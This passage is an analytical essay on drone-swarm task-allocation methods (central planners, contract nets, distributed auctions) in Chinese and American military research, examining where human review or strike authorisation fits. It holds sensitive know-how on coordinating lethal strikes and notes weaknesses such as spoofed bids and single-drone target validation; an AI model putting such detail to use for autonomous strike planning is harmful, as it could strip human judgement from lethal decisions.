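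A common measure of such a set is its hypervolume. For two quantities, this is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every plan on both. With the reference point at 700 km and 70 minutes, plans A, B and C cover 8,060 units. If a better algorithm cut B's time to 38 minutes, the area would grow by 11 per cent. With the reference point at 1,000 km and 100 minutes, the same improvement would increase the area by 4 per cent. A percentage gain in hypervolume therefore means little without the reference point, and it doesn't show the percentage saved in distance or time.

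### What the tests found

*A Knee Point Based Coevolution Multi-objective Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithm* (Wang Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of search to strikes by mixed fleets. The team comes from Wuhan University, Tsinghua University and the National University of Defense Technology. The algorithm's two objectives are total flight distance and completion time. Every target needs observation, attack and evaluation, so 24 targets make 72 tasks.

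Each particle in this design encodes a plan in three rows. The first lists target numbers, such as 1-2-2-1-3-1-3-2-3, with each target appearing three times, once per task. The second names the drones, and the third gives the seconds of observation or the munitions that each drone uses. Several drones can share a task, so the paper's example has 15 drone entries for nine tasks. The algorithm moves particles toward better ones through a form of crossover, makes small random changes to keep the plans varied, and updates the archive using a rule based on knee points.

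The four test cases range from 6 targets and 14 drones to 24 targets and 20 drones. In the largest, 11 scouts and 9 armed drones cover an area of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres. The armed drones carry 82 munitions, more than the 56 the targets require. The targets in the larger cases mostly repeat the same six combinations of required observation time, munitions and evaluation time.

The new method had the highest average hypervolume in every case, beating the best of four other methods by about 1 per cent in the smallest case and 4 per cent in the largest. In the largest case, however, the standard deviation between its runs (6.3 million) was greater than its lead (4.8 million), and its worst run fell below the other method's average. The average advantage may well be real, but a staff officer who runs the program once could easily get a poorer set of plans than the older method would have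 given.

Rankings also change from test to test. The same team published another particle swarm method in 2021, and Li and colleagues credit it with significant advantages over comparable algorithms. In the 2023 tests, that earlier method came fourth out of five in all four cases. The new method's average on the largest case also varies from 96 to 118 million between the paper's comparisons, perhaps because the reference point changed.

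Researchers at the China University of Mining and Technology reported larger gains in 2025, in a disaster-rescue problem with 48 drones. Their particle-swarm algorithm shares search results between a main and an auxiliary population of plans. It represents the value of a rescue as an interval that changes over time, and it penalises plans that exceed a drone's range. The method scored 11.8 to 26.1 per cent higher than several recent algorithms on a hypervolume measure. One computer can hold both populations of candidate plans, although the researchers present them as a way to move beyond the traditional centralised framework.

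In a study from Beihang University, *Cooperative Coverage Mission Planning for Multi-UAV Based on the Dual-Ring Dynamic Scheduler*, a large gain in hypervolume came with smaller but still useful time savings. The study's improved version of NSGA-II raised the hypervolume by 49 per cent over the standard one, but cut total execution time by about 13 per cent and the longest execution time by about 24 per cent.

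How much a person decides by choosing a plan from the front depends on the objectives. The model by Wang Feng and colleagues requires all 72 tasks to be done, because otherwise the shortest and fastest plan would be not to fly at all. Every plan on the front therefore attacks all 24 targets, and a commander choosing between plans can change the drones, the order and the timing, but not which targets are attacked. The model also assigns no values to the targets. In the rescue model, value is part of what the algorithm optimises, so choosing a different plan may change which people get help first. Some designs reserve this choice for a pilot or commander, while others let the software pick a plan from the front and send it out.

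### Where the computer sits

A central planner could run at a ground station, on a crewed aircraft or on a lead drone, and many papers don't specify which. Wang Feng and colleagues' model has symbols for drones, targets and tasks, but none for a computer or a radio link. Bi and colleagues refer only to a control centre with a fixed role. *Role Assignment Mechanism of Unmanned Swarm Organization Reconstruction* is more specific. It describes a swarm in which a few nodes are control platforms and the rest are dispersed and mobile, which shows how orders travel but not whether the control platforms are crewed.

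Where the plan is computed greatly affects how easily people can review it. At a ground station, staff can put the plan on a large map and argue about it. A pilot has a smaller screen and must also fly the aircraft. If a lead drone computes the plan, nobody sees it unless the drone transmits it. A plan with 72 tasks should fit into a few kilobytes, so transmitting it would be easy enough, but someone needs time to look at it.

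In the largest case Wang Feng and colleagues tested, a reviewer who got the plan as the drones set off would have perhaps two or three minutes before the first strikes. The drones start scattered among the targets, which suggests a swarm already in the air. One armed drone starts about five kilometres from a target and could reach it in some 32 seconds, but it has to wait for the observation, which takes a single scout 150 seconds. If several scouts shared the work, the reviewer would have less time.

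### The case against a central planner, and the reply

Critics usually object that a central planner is a single point of failure and needs a lot of communication. If the planning computer or its link fails, nobody can revise the plan. In a large swarm, the computer must also collect the state of every drone and send every order. Contract nets and distributed auctions avoid this by having the drones bid among themselves.

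Both objections are strong for planning in flight but weak for planning beforehand. Once the drones carry the plan, they don't need the central computer unless something unexpected happens. A second computer with the same data would also reduce the risk of failure. Li and colleagues write that central methods demand heavy real-time computing and communication in large swarms, but they make a similar complaint about distributed methods, which they say require communication across the whole swarm.

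The best argument for a central planner is that it produces a complete plan that a person can read before launch. *Multi aircraft cooperative guidance technology considering collision avoidance constraint task allocation* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) includes such a plan for 36 drones and 36 moving targets. It assigns drone 1 to target 12, drone 2 to target 35, and so on. Any central planner could deliver a plan in this form, though this one didn't come from a genetic algorithm or a particle swarm. An officer could check in a few minutes that every target in the plan is on the approved list.

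In the same study, with 36 targets in formation and only last-moment collision avoidance, 8.2 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs were free of collisions between drones. The share rose to 76.5 per cent when the assignment itself took account of where the drones' paths would cross. Both plans are lists of 36 pairs of numbers, and a reader could not tell from the pairs which one would make the drones collide. The target table of Wang Feng and colleagues would not help an officer check the list either, since it contains only coordinates, times and munitions.

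A person checking the plan therefore needs a map, a description of each target, a simulation of the flight and enough time to use them. Stopping the search early could free some of that time. According to Li and colleagues, the plans from Shima and Schumacher's genetic algorithm only improve as it runs, so a user can stop it early and keep the best plan found so far. If the last few minutes of computing would improve the plan by only a per cent or two, they are probably better used for checking it.

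## Contract net: announcing tasks and awarding them to bidders

A contract net awards one task at a time to one of the drones that bid for it, whereas a central planner computes all the pairings together. No complete plan exists in a contract net until the last award, so a person who wants to influence the assignments must do so before or during the bidding.

The protocol predates drone swarms. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes it for computers that divide a problem among themselves and demonstrates it on a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic.

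### From announcement to contract

An announcement in Smith's protocol has four main parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. For a strike on a radar, the announcement might give the radar's position, limit bidding to drones with an anti-radar missile, require each bid to include the drone's arrival time and remaining fuel, and set a deadline of five seconds.

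Bidders and managers both make choices. In the sensor network, each sensor node ranks the announcements it has received by distance and bids to the nearest manager just before the deadline. The manager then selects bidders that cover its area with a suitable variety of sensors. If a manager gets a good enough bid before the deadline, it can award the task immediately. If nobody bids, it can ask for immediate replies to find out whether the other nodes are busy, are unqualified or have ranked the task too low.

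The winner of an ordinary award doesn't confirm it, because a bid is binding. A node may have several bids open, and if it wins more than one task, it queues them. Smith accepted the possible delay because allowing refusals would require at least one extra message per transaction. But a one-way attack drone destroys itself on its first target, so a second target in its queue would remain assigned to a drone that no longer exists. With a confirmation step, the drone could refuse the second award, and the manager could turn to another bidder.

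Smith allows a node to refuse an award when the manager skips the bidding and sends the award directly to that node. An operator who orders a particular drone to a particular target does much the same as that manager. *Bottom-up mechanism and improved contract net protocol for the dynamic task planning* (2020), which deals with Earth observation, adds a contract-signing message to all bidders, so the losers also learn the result. Smith decided against notifying losers because it would probably increase message traffic a great deal.

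After the award, the manager can still cancel the contract with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts. It can also have the contractor report an interim result and then stop until the manager tells it to continue. Smith meant this for computations that deliver their results one by one, but it could also be used for strike authorisation, with the drone finding the radar, sending a picture and waiting for approval. The contract net therefore doesn't force a design to leave out this pause.

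### What a bid contains

The bids in Smith's sensor network describe the bidder's position and sensors, and the manager scores them. In RISE, an American swarm system presented in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), each drone calculates its own bid from its distance to the job, battery life, physical condition and a few other factors.

The content of the drones' bids affects what an operator can see. Suppose drone A is 2 kilometres from a radar with 30 per cent of its battery left, and drone B is 5 kilometres away with 90 per cent. If the drones send these figures, an operator can weigh distance against battery charge, and might keep A back because it would struggle to return. If they send only scores, say 0.71 and 0.64, whoever wrote the scoring formula has already decided how much each factor counts.

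Smith also warned against reducing a task's importance to a single number, since that assumes all nodes agree on what is important and that importance has only one dimension. Drone designs often use such a number anyway. *Cooperative task assignment method of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle formation* (Liu Yuefeng and Zhang An, 2010) adds task priority to the bidding for both pre-assignment and reassignment. If the crew members set the priorities, they influence every later award without taking part in it.

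### Who the manager is

Any node can be a manager in Smith's protocol, and a node can manage one task while carrying out another. In a drone swarm, the manager may be a ground station, a crewed aircraft or whichever drone finds the task. The messages can be the same in each case, but the human role differs a lot.

Suppose a radar switches on during a mission. If an operator at a ground station is the manager, the operator decides whether to announce the radar as a task, and therefore whether it joins the target list. The operator also sets the task's priority, picks one of the bidders and can make the award count as strike authorisation. If the drone that detected the radar is the manager, its software makes all four decisions, perhaps in under a second, and no person takes part unless the designer adds a step for one.

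A person and a computer on the ground can also share the manager's role. In RISE, the operator's tactical input creates the jobs, and a central system collects the bids and chooses which drone does each job. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* gives better control of the swarm as one reason for awarding jobs centrally, because it is clear which drones will probably take each one.

*Distributed cooperative target assignment method* (2014), by Wan, Yao and colleagues, mostly from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, extends the contract net protocol to teams in which crewed aircraft control uncrewed ones. A pilot in such a team could write the announcements and choose the winners, or leave both to the aircraft's computer. Some designs build the pilot's preferences into the awards. By contrast, *Target Allocation Algorithm Based Distributed Market Mechanism*, on air combat beyond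 visual range, has a coordinating agent announce the targets.

A drone acting as manager may also have a narrow role. In *Discrete Pigeon Inspired Simulated Annealing Algorithm*, a drone that already has a task puts it up for bids, and the winner takes it over. The target was on the list before the bidding began, so the manager changes only which drone is assigned to it.

Subcontracting makes the manager harder to identify. In Smith's protocol, a contractor may split its task and award the parts to others, and so become the manager of the new contracts. An officer might award "suppress the air defences in this valley" to drone 4, which then finds three radars and announces a strike on each. The officer managed the only contract a person saw, but drone 4 drew up the target list.

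### The Chinese papers since 2007

Chinese researchers were adapting the protocol to armed drones by October 2005, when the journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* received *Distributed Cooperative Mission Control Based on Contract Mechanism* (Long, Chen and Shen, 2007) from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The paper combines distributed bidding with limited central control. The drones can operate at different levels of autonomy under the supervision of a mission control station. How much a person decides therefore depends partly on the level chosen, and the same contract net could run with an attentive supervisor or with one who rarely intervenes.

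The design also adds conditional contracts, which coordinate the drones while they carry out their tasks. Such a contract could, for example, commit an armed drone to strike only after a scout has finished. A network of time constraints synchronizes the drones' tactical actions.

Long, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *Distributed Task Allocation & Coordination Technique of Multiple UCAVs for Cooperative Tasks*, deal with such timing during the bidding, so a drone that can reach a target but not at the right moment can be ruled out before the award. They also used Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to the next, to analyse whether the negotiation works correctly and produces feasible results. This analysis is stronger evidence than a few successful simulations, but it concerns the exchange of messages, not the choice of targets.

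Qian, Xia and Liu published a task assignment scheme based on the contract net in the *Journal of System Simulation* in 2011. *Distributed weapon target assignment algorithm based on extended contract net protocol* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2011) applied the protocol to networked air-defence missiles and extended it in six ways, including changes to the conditions for announcing a task, the rule for picking a winner and the types of contract. Zhen Ziyang and colleagues used an improved contract net for target assignment in a mixed drone swarm in 2021, and Qin and colleagues adapted the protocol to swarms that work in subgroups and meet sudden targets.

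### When an early award spoils a later one

A manager that awards each task to the best bidder can produce a worse overall plan. In the basic model's example of two drones and two targets, if each drone can take only one target, A wins the first with a bid of 9 and B is left with the second. This gives a total of 11, although 16 is possible.

Designers can let the drones trade tasks after the awards. In a sell contract, a drone passes a task to another drone that can do it better. A buy contract is the same transfer, started by the drone that wants the task. Neither helps here because A and B are both full, but a swap contract lets them exchange targets in one step, which raises the total from 11 to 16.

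Swapping targets in pairs can also stop short of the best assignment. Suppose drones A, B and C each score 5 on the target they hold. A would score 9 on B's target, B would score 9 on C's, and C would score 9 on A's, while every other pairing scores 0. If any two drones swap, one goes up to 9 and the other drops to 0, so the total falls from 15 to 14. If all three switch at once to the targets they score 9 on, the total rises to 27. The drones can find such exchanges only by negotiating in larger groups, which takes more messages.

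These trades change which drone attacks each target but leave the target list the same. A commander who approved only the list has no reason to object. One who approved the pairings, perhaps because drone A carries a smaller warhead and its target is near houses, would need to approve the new pairings.

Awarding tasks separately can also cause deadlock, with two drones each waiting for the other to scout its target. *Multi-UAV Distributed Task Allocation with Precedence Constraints*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University, presents a contract net that avoids this. Its deadlock test uses only local information and looks for closed loops in the order of the tasks.

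### A two-layer contract net

In August 2025, Wang Chen, Zhu Cheng and Lei Hongtao published *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* in the *Journal of Electronics & Information Technology*. Long, Chen and Shen had a mission control station watching over the drones, but this paper assumes that the enemy may disrupt the command structure. Its units are combat units in general, not only drones, and the authors describe the groups these units form as company-level.

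The software first groups the units by their positions on the map. It places several centres, attaches each unit to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its units, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. More groups always allow a closer fit, so the program tries several numbers of groups and picks the one at which the rate of improvement changes most sharply. The software ignores weapons when grouping, so a group can consist of neighbours that are poorly equipped for the tasks around them.

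The groups then bid for tasks based on net effectiveness, calculated from figures for attack, defence and value. Units within the winning group then bid, and a load-balancing factor helps spread the work. Another round of bidding reallocates tasks that nobody took and tries to exchange those that lower the total.

The worked case has 12 units and 20 tasks. The software forms groups of three, five and four units and assigns all 20 tasks, for a total effectiveness of 2,134. Wang Chen and colleagues compared the method with a single-layer contract net and with random allocation in two sets of six runs:

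| Set and method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, random | 64 | 392 | −76 | −57 | 158 | −81 |
| First set, single-layer | 1,632 | 1,408 | 1,587 | 1,714 | 1,981 | 1,847 |
| First set, two-layer | 2,134 | 2,061 | 2,335 | 1,924 | 2,730 | 1,916 |
| Second set, random | 2,259 | 5,939 | 2,743 | 3,503 | 1,306 | 11,046 |
| Second set, single-layer | 8,579 | 7,458 | 6,948 | 8,710 | 6,300 | 6,319 |
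| Second set, two-layer | 14,459 | 12,949 | 12,203 | 14,270 | 10,367 | 14,538 |

The two-layer method performed best in all 12 runs. Its lead over the single-layer contract net ranged from 4 to 47 per cent in the first set and from 64 to 130 per cent in the second. However, the single-layer version may be a weak baseline. Random allocation, which scored 11,046, easily outperformed it in the last run of the second set. These comparisons don't measure how far the new method is from the best possible plan.

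In the plan that scored 2,134 points, task 12 alone contributes 485 points when unit 8 does it, almost as much as the plan's lead of 502 over the single-layer method. Task 9 has the highest value (95) and the highest priority (10) but adds only 131 points, while task 16, with a value of 18 and a priority of 3, adds 188. The score depends heavily on which unit does each task, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean that the important tasks went well.

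Three tasks have negative scores, and dropping them would raise the total to 2,164. Two units have nothing else to do. Unit 12 has no task, although it is about 3 map units from task 8. That task went to unit 2, which has to travel about 32 map units from its previous task to reach it. Perhaps unit 12 was too weak, since its attack and defence figures are low, or another group had won the task before it could bid. A staff officer would probably ask about the negative scores and about unit 12, but the method is meant for situations in which the staff may be out of reach.

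Even when the command structure is disrupted, the bidding relies on a task table that already gives each of the 20 tasks a position, a value and a priority. Whoever filled in the table therefore controls the target list and much of the valuation. The software forms the groups and does the matching. The table has no column for strike authorisation, and the paper lists a shorter kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) among the benefits.

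### Messages and missing managers

A contract net can require a lot of radio traffic. With 30 drones and 40 targets, auctioning each target once takes 40 announcements, up to 1,200 bids and 40 awards, plus up to 1,160 more messages if every losing bidder is notified. Even so, Bi and colleagues rate the class of methods that includes market mechanisms as highly scalable.

Most remedies reduce the number of bidders. If only ten of the 30 drones meet the conditions in the announcement, the maximum falls from 1,200 bids to 400. Smith also lets only idle nodes bid. When most nodes are busy, an idle one can advertise itself and wait for a direct award. *Research on Cooperation of Multiple Agent Based on Contract-Net Model* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006), which deals with software services rather than drones, sorts bidders into three grades by ability and past success, so that most of the cooperation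 takes place within the top grade. A drone version would save messages but might overlook a lower-grade drone next to the target.

Grouping units can also reduce the number of bids. In the worked case with 12 units, a single-layer contract net could need 240 bids for the 20 tasks. Two layers would need 144, with 60 from the groups and 84 from the units inside the winning groups, provided that a group can bid without asking its members first and no task needs a second round. RISE's developers limited traffic by collecting all bids and centralising the awards, although critics of central planners usually complain that they need too much communication.

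Reducing the number of messages doesn't give an operator more time to decide. If an operator takes 30 seconds to consider each award, 40 awards take 20 minutes, while the drones may need only a few seconds to bid. Smith didn't regard time as critical, since a late bid at worst leads to a less suitable contractor. Delay does more harm when the target is a missile launcher about to drive away, and a designer may be tempted to let the software award the task as soon as the first good bid arrives.

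The protocol also needs at least one working manager. Smith argued that no single node's failure could completely block the negotiation, and that a manager could detect the loss of a contractor and announce the task again. The first point holds only if other nodes can act as managers. If a crewed aircraft is the only manager and the enemy shoots it down, all new awards stop, and the drones already under contract have no manager to report to.

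Letting a drone take over as manager solves that problem, but it also hands the crew's decisions to the software when the crew can no longer object. A designer could restrict the takeover to tasks the crew had already announced. The surviving drones could then reassign those tasks after further losses, but they couldn't add new targets.

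## Distributed auctions: raising prices until no drone wants to switch

In a contract net, each award is final once the manager makes it, so a good early award can force a bad one later. In an auction algorithm, a drone can lose its target to a higher bid until bidding stops. As the price of its best target rises, a drone gives that target up if another drone would lose more by going elsewhere, so the drones don't need to swap targets afterwards.

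### Value minus price

Bertsekas first proposed the auction method in 1979 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His *Auction Algorithms* describes it as a market in which people compete for objects. In a swarm, the bidders are drones and the objects are targets. Every target $j$ has a price $p_j$, which can start at zero. Nobody pays this price, and it only makes a contested target less attractive to other drones.

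The profit of drone $i$ from target $j$ is its score minus the price, $s_{ij} - p_j$. A drone without a target bids for the one that offers the highest profit and raises its price by

$$\gamma_i = \text{best profit} - \text{second-best profit} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number chosen by the designer. Raising the price by the gap alone would make the drone's two best targets equally profitable, so with $\varepsilon$ on top the drone overpays slightly. The bidder takes the target, and the drone that held it before has to bid again. The auction ends when every drone has a target.

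Without $\varepsilon$, the auction might never end. Suppose three drones each score 10 against either of two radars and 0 against a third target. The gap between the radars is zero, so no bid changes a price, and the drones can take the radars from each other forever. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, each bid raises a radar's price until the third target is the most profitable choice for one of the drones.

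In the two-drone example with the weight $w = 0.7$, the auction ends after three bids. D1 scores 0.39, 0.29 and 0.19 against T1, T2 and T3, and D2 scores 0.36, 0.23 and 0.25. All prices start at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005.

| Bid | Drone | Profit from T1 | Profit from T2 | Profit from T3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | **0.39** | 0.29 | 0.19 | T1 rises to 0.105 |
| 2 | D2 | **0.255** | 0.23 | 0.25 | T1 rises to 0.115 |
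| 3 | D1 | 0.275 | **0.29** | 0.19 | T2 rises to 0.02 |

D1 loses T1 to the second bid. At T1's new price, D1 profits more from T2 and takes it unopposed. D1 attacks T2 and D2 attacks T1, for a total of 0.65, the best of the six possible plans.

Bertsekas proves that with $n$ bidders, the final total is never more than $n\varepsilon$ below the best possible. Here that margin is 0.01, which is too wide to rule out the second-best plan, with its score of 0.64. Any $\varepsilon$ below 0.005 would guarantee the best plan, because all the scores are whole hundredths.

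A larger $\varepsilon$ can change which targets the drones attack. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, D1's first bid raises the price of T1 to 0.12. D2 would then make a profit of 0.24 on T1 but 0.25 on T3, so it takes T3 and the auction ends. The drones attack T1 and T3 instead of T1 and T2. Here $\varepsilon$ determines whether T2 or T3 is hit, just as the weight $w$ did between T1 and T3, although a commander would probably regard $\varepsilon$ as a technical setting.

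A very small $\varepsilon$ can slow the auction, because the number of bidding rounds tends to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A value ten times smaller can mean about ten times as many rounds. Bertsekas recommends running the auction several times with a shrinking $\varepsilon$, starting each run from the prices of the previous one.

Prices also solve the contract net's problem in the basic model's example, where drone A scores 9 and 8 against two targets and drone B scores 8 and 2. A bids just over 1 for the first target. B's alternative is worth only 2, so B raises the price to just over 6, and A switches to the second target. The total score is 16, compared with 11 when the targets were awarded separately.

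### A consensus step in place of the auctioneer

In the simplest auction, either one auctioneer keeps the prices or all the bidders read and write a shared memory. Drones with short-range radios may have neither. Zavlanos, Spesivtsev and Pappas (2008), in *A Distributed Auction Algorithm for the Assignment Problem*, give every bidder its own copy of the price list and of the list of highest bidders.

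In each round, a drone compares its lists with those of its radio neighbours and adopts the highest price for each target. This consensus step works because prices never fall during an auction, so the highest price is also the most recent. If two drones bid the same amount, the higher-numbered drone wins. A drone whose target now has a higher bidder picks a new target and bids again.

Suppose D1 and D2 make their first bids before either has received a message. On their own lists, D1 raises T1 to 0.105 and D2 raises it to 0.115. After they exchange messages, both lists show 0.115 with D2 as the highest bidder, and D1 turns to T2, so the result is the same as before.

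With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, however, whether the swarm attacks T2 or T3 depends on how quickly a radio message arrives. If D1's bid reaches D2 before D2 bids, the drones attack T1 and T3, as above. If both bid at the same moment, D2 wins T1 with 0.13 against D1's 0.12, and D1 goes to T2.

Zavlanos and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with up to 100 bidders and random scores. With a large $\varepsilon$, the final total depended on whether the bidders formed a chain, a fully linked network or a random one. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the effect disappeared. The chain was slowest because news of a bid had to pass through every bidder in between.

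The delay also affects when a drone can safely stop. In a chain of eight drones, a bid from one end needs seven exchanges to reach the other, so one round without a price change doesn't show that the bidding is over. Zavlanos and colleagues end the auction once all prices have stayed the same for as many rounds as there are links in the longest path in the network. The margin of $n\varepsilon$ still holds as long as the network stays connected.

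When the auction ends, every drone has the same list of winners. An operator in contact with any one drone could therefore download the complete plan, which weakens the argument that only a central planner can produce a plan that a person can read before the attack. The operator would still need time to read it and a way to object.

A ground station could use the price list to keep drones away from a target. If it joined the network as an extra bidder and entered a price of 1,000 for the target, every drone would adopt that price and avoid the target. Zavlanos and colleagues do not include such a station in their model. An enemy who could send false bids could do the same thing, and because prices only rise, the drones could not lower the false price by bidding.

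Xu Ke, Gong Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAV Task Assignment for Grouped Tasks Based on Distribution Auction Algorithm*, applied these ideas to a military mission. Twenty drones leave a base to carry out 60 tasks, including reconnaissance, strikes, assessment and supply drops, in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres. The tasks form four groups of 15, and each drone takes three tasks, at most one from each group. The researchers first use an auction with a shared price store, then replace the store with exchanges between neighbouring drones.

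With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the auction reached a total of 1,127.9 in half a second, while Lingo, a commercial optimisation program, reached 1,140.7 in three seconds. In the largest test, with 50 drones and 500 tasks, the auction came within 0.7 per cent of Lingo's total and took 14 seconds instead of 82. These are computing times and don't include radio delays. If 20 drones formed a chain, each bidding round could need up to 19 exchanges, so the 20 or so rounds that the auction takes at this setting could require about 380.

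In Xu Ke and colleagues' model, the score for pairing a drone with a task is the task's value plus a term for how well the drone suits it, minus a penalty for the flight. But the model also requires every task to be carried out by some drone, so the task values add the same amount to every permitted plan and don't affect which drone gets which task. A commander could value one strike a hundred times as highly as another without changing the plan. The simulation uses random scores between 0 and 20, and the model has no term for permission to strike.

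### Several tasks for one drone

The best-known way to let one drone hold several tasks is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which is also American. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009), a paper from MIT, presented an auction for one task per vehicle and extended it to several tasks with this algorithm. The simulated strike with 30 drones and 40 targets uses the same algorithm.

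Each drone first builds a bundle, an ordered set of tasks, by adding one task at a time. For each task, it bids the number of points the task would add to its total. The drones then exchange bids, and the highest bid for each task wins. They repeat both steps until nothing changes.

Losing one task can make the later bids in a bundle wrong. Suppose a target is worth 20 points minus one for every minute until a drone arrives. Drone A can reach target P in 4 minutes and bids 16. From P it can reach target Q at minute 9, so it bids 11 for Q. Drone B is only 3 minutes from P and wins it with a bid of 17. Drone A could now fly directly to Q in 6 minutes, which is worth 14 points, so it has to give up Q as well and bid again. If it kept its old bid of 11, another drone with a bid of 12 would win Q and arrive two minutes later than A could have.

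In the bundle algorithm, the highest bidder wins a task and keeps it unless another drone bids more, whereas Bertsekas's auction raises prices step by step. In the example with drones A and B, the bundle algorithm again gives a total of 11 if each drone can take only one task. It handles sequences of tasks easily but lacks the $n\varepsilon$ guarantee.

Chinese researchers have adapted it in several ways. Li Xiangmin and colleagues based their scheme of scouts and armed drones on it, adding payload limits, time windows and links between parts of a task. Jia, Xu and colleagues at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center extended it to tasks that need several drones at once in *Decentralized Multi-agent Task Planning for Heterogeneous UAV Swarm* (2020). *A Multi-Target Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm for Distributed Target Assignment*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University,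 uses a consensus-based auction for air combat beyond visual range because central algorithms can be slow and unreliable there.

These methods depend on messages getting through eventually. Liu and Zhang study rescue drones that often lose contact with each other. They explain that when separated groups meet again, the consensus step compares only the current bids and ignores how far each drone has already flown. A drone close to its goal can therefore lose it to another drone, turn around and arrive too late at its next task.

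Their rescue algorithm counters this by lowering the score of tasks outside a drone's own region and locking a task during the drone's final approach. In simulations where both ran during the flight, it completed about seven percentage points more of the tasks than the bundle algorithm's rules. The lock is harmless when a drone is delivering medicine, but anyone using the algorithm for strikes would have to decide whether a person's order to abort could override it.

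### Three auctions for one strike

Targets that need detection, attack and damage assessment complicate the auction, because bidding for an attack makes no sense if no drone will detect the target first. In *A heterogeneous multi-task assignment algorithm based on multi-round distributed auction* (2025), Lü Ye, Zhou Rui and colleagues hold a separate auction for each job. Three of the five authors are at Beihang University in Beijing, one is at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, and one, Di Bin, is at Unit 32806 of the PLA. Di and Zhou had published an auction for such ordered jobs in 2013 that treated each of a drone's abilities as a separate bidder.

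In the 2025 design, a drone may be able to do one, two or all three of the jobs. It can take at most one target in each auction. The objective function adds a third index $k$ for the job:

$$\max \sum_i \sum_j \sum_k \delta_j(k)\, V_{ij}^k\, x_{ij}^k.$$

$V_{ij}^k$ is the score for drone $i$ doing job $k$ at target $j$. The factor $\delta_j(k)$ is 1 if some drone has been assigned the previous job at that target and 0 if not. An attack on a target therefore adds nothing to the total if no drone has been assigned to detect that target.

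The auctions follow Bertsekas's bidding rule and the price exchange of Zavlanos and colleagues. Between them, the drones run a further consensus step on which targets remain valid:

1. Each drone that won a valid target in the last auction, and can do the job, marks that target as valid for the next one.
2. The drones exchange these marks with their neighbours. If any drone has marked a target as valid, all the others adopt the mark.
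3. They also agree on the lowest score that any drone has for a valid target.
4. Each drone lowers its scores for all other targets below that figure, so that it bids for them only when no valid target is left.

Lü and colleagues call targets that fail this test virtual targets. The program also adds virtual targets when drones outnumber real targets. Otherwise, eight drones competing for six targets would outbid each other endlessly. A drone that wins a virtual target has no job in that round.

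In the consensus step, one drone's mark is enough to make a target valid, and the other drones have no way to reject it. This is sensible if the only purpose is to inform the rest of the swarm that a detector has been found, because most drones don't have that information at first. It would be a poor rule for deciding whether an object is really a military target, since one mistaken drone would override seven correct ones.

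### What happened in the two cases

Lü and colleagues tested the method with eight drones, first against ten targets and then against six. They linked the drones in a chain, the weakest network that still connects them all. The drones' abilities differed between the cases.

| | Ten targets | Six targets |
|---|---|---|
| Drones able to detect | 6 | 7 |
| Targets given a detector | 6 | 6 |
| Drones able to attack | 6 | 5 |
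| Targets given an attacker | 6 | 5 |
| Drones able to assess damage | 3 | 2 |
| Targets given an assessment | 3 | 2 |

In the first case, the six detecting drones took targets 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The six armed drones then took the same targets, half of which also received an assessment. In the second case, all six targets received a detector, but target 3 received no attacker and so became virtual before the last auction. Three targets were due for attack without a damage check afterwards.

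The first auction, for detection, thus determined which targets the swarm would attack in the ten-target case. The armed drones had exactly as many valid targets as they could take, so their auction decided only which drone attacked which target. All ten targets had the same importance, so distance alone ruled out targets 1, 2, 5 and 10. An officer who wanted a say in which targets the swarm attacked would have had to intervene before the detection auction, even though the drones in that auction were bidding only to detect targets.

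Separate auctions can also miss the plan with the shortest total distance. Suppose a scout is 10 kilometres from target X and 12 from target Y, while the only armed drone is 50 kilometres from X and 10 from Y. The detection auction sends the scout to X, and the armed drone has to follow, so they fly 60 kilometres in total. If both went to Y, they would fly 22. Lü and colleagues describe their result as the shortest total route, but they don't compare it with an exact solution or another algorithm.

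They also write that the method serves important targets first. The score combines distance with an importance grade, but the first case can't test that claim because all the grades are equal, and they give no new grades for the second case. The scale is also unclear, because the text places the drones and targets in areas 50 metres wide while the maps have axes in kilometres.

### Ten targets known before detection

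Every drone needs its distance to each target to bid in the first auction, so the targets have numbers, positions and importance grades before any drone has "detected" them. Detection here must mean something like a closer look at a known place. The target list comes from outside the algorithm, and the paper doesn't say who draws it up.

The detecting drone's findings have no effect on the attack. The factor $\delta_j(k)$ records whether a drone has received the detection job, not whether it found anything, and the consensus step checks only the drone's ability and the validity of its target. All three auctions can finish before the first drone reaches its target. If the drone sent to target 7 found an empty field or a bus, the algorithm would have no variable to record this, and the attack on target 7 would stay in the plan.

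In the ten-target case, six targets are attacked, four of them by the drone that detected them. In the six-target case, drone 1 alone detects, attacks and assesses target 2. This saves flying time, but no second sensor observes these targets before the attack, so a mistake by the first is likely to go unnoticed.

The only condition for moving from detection to attack is therefore that the drones agree some drone has the detection job. A drone moves on to the next auction only after its lists have stayed unchanged for a certain number of checks, which rises with a setting called $\eta$. This wait allows time for late messages from other drones and includes no step for a person to respond.

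Lü and colleagues tested this wait in a smaller scenario with five drones and five targets, where every drone could do all three jobs. To imitate delays, the program picked one drone at random for each step of the calculation. They ran it ten times at each of five values of $\eta$. With $\eta$ at 2, no run gave the correct assignment, and with $\eta$ at 10, all ten did. Higher values also made every drone calculate for longer.

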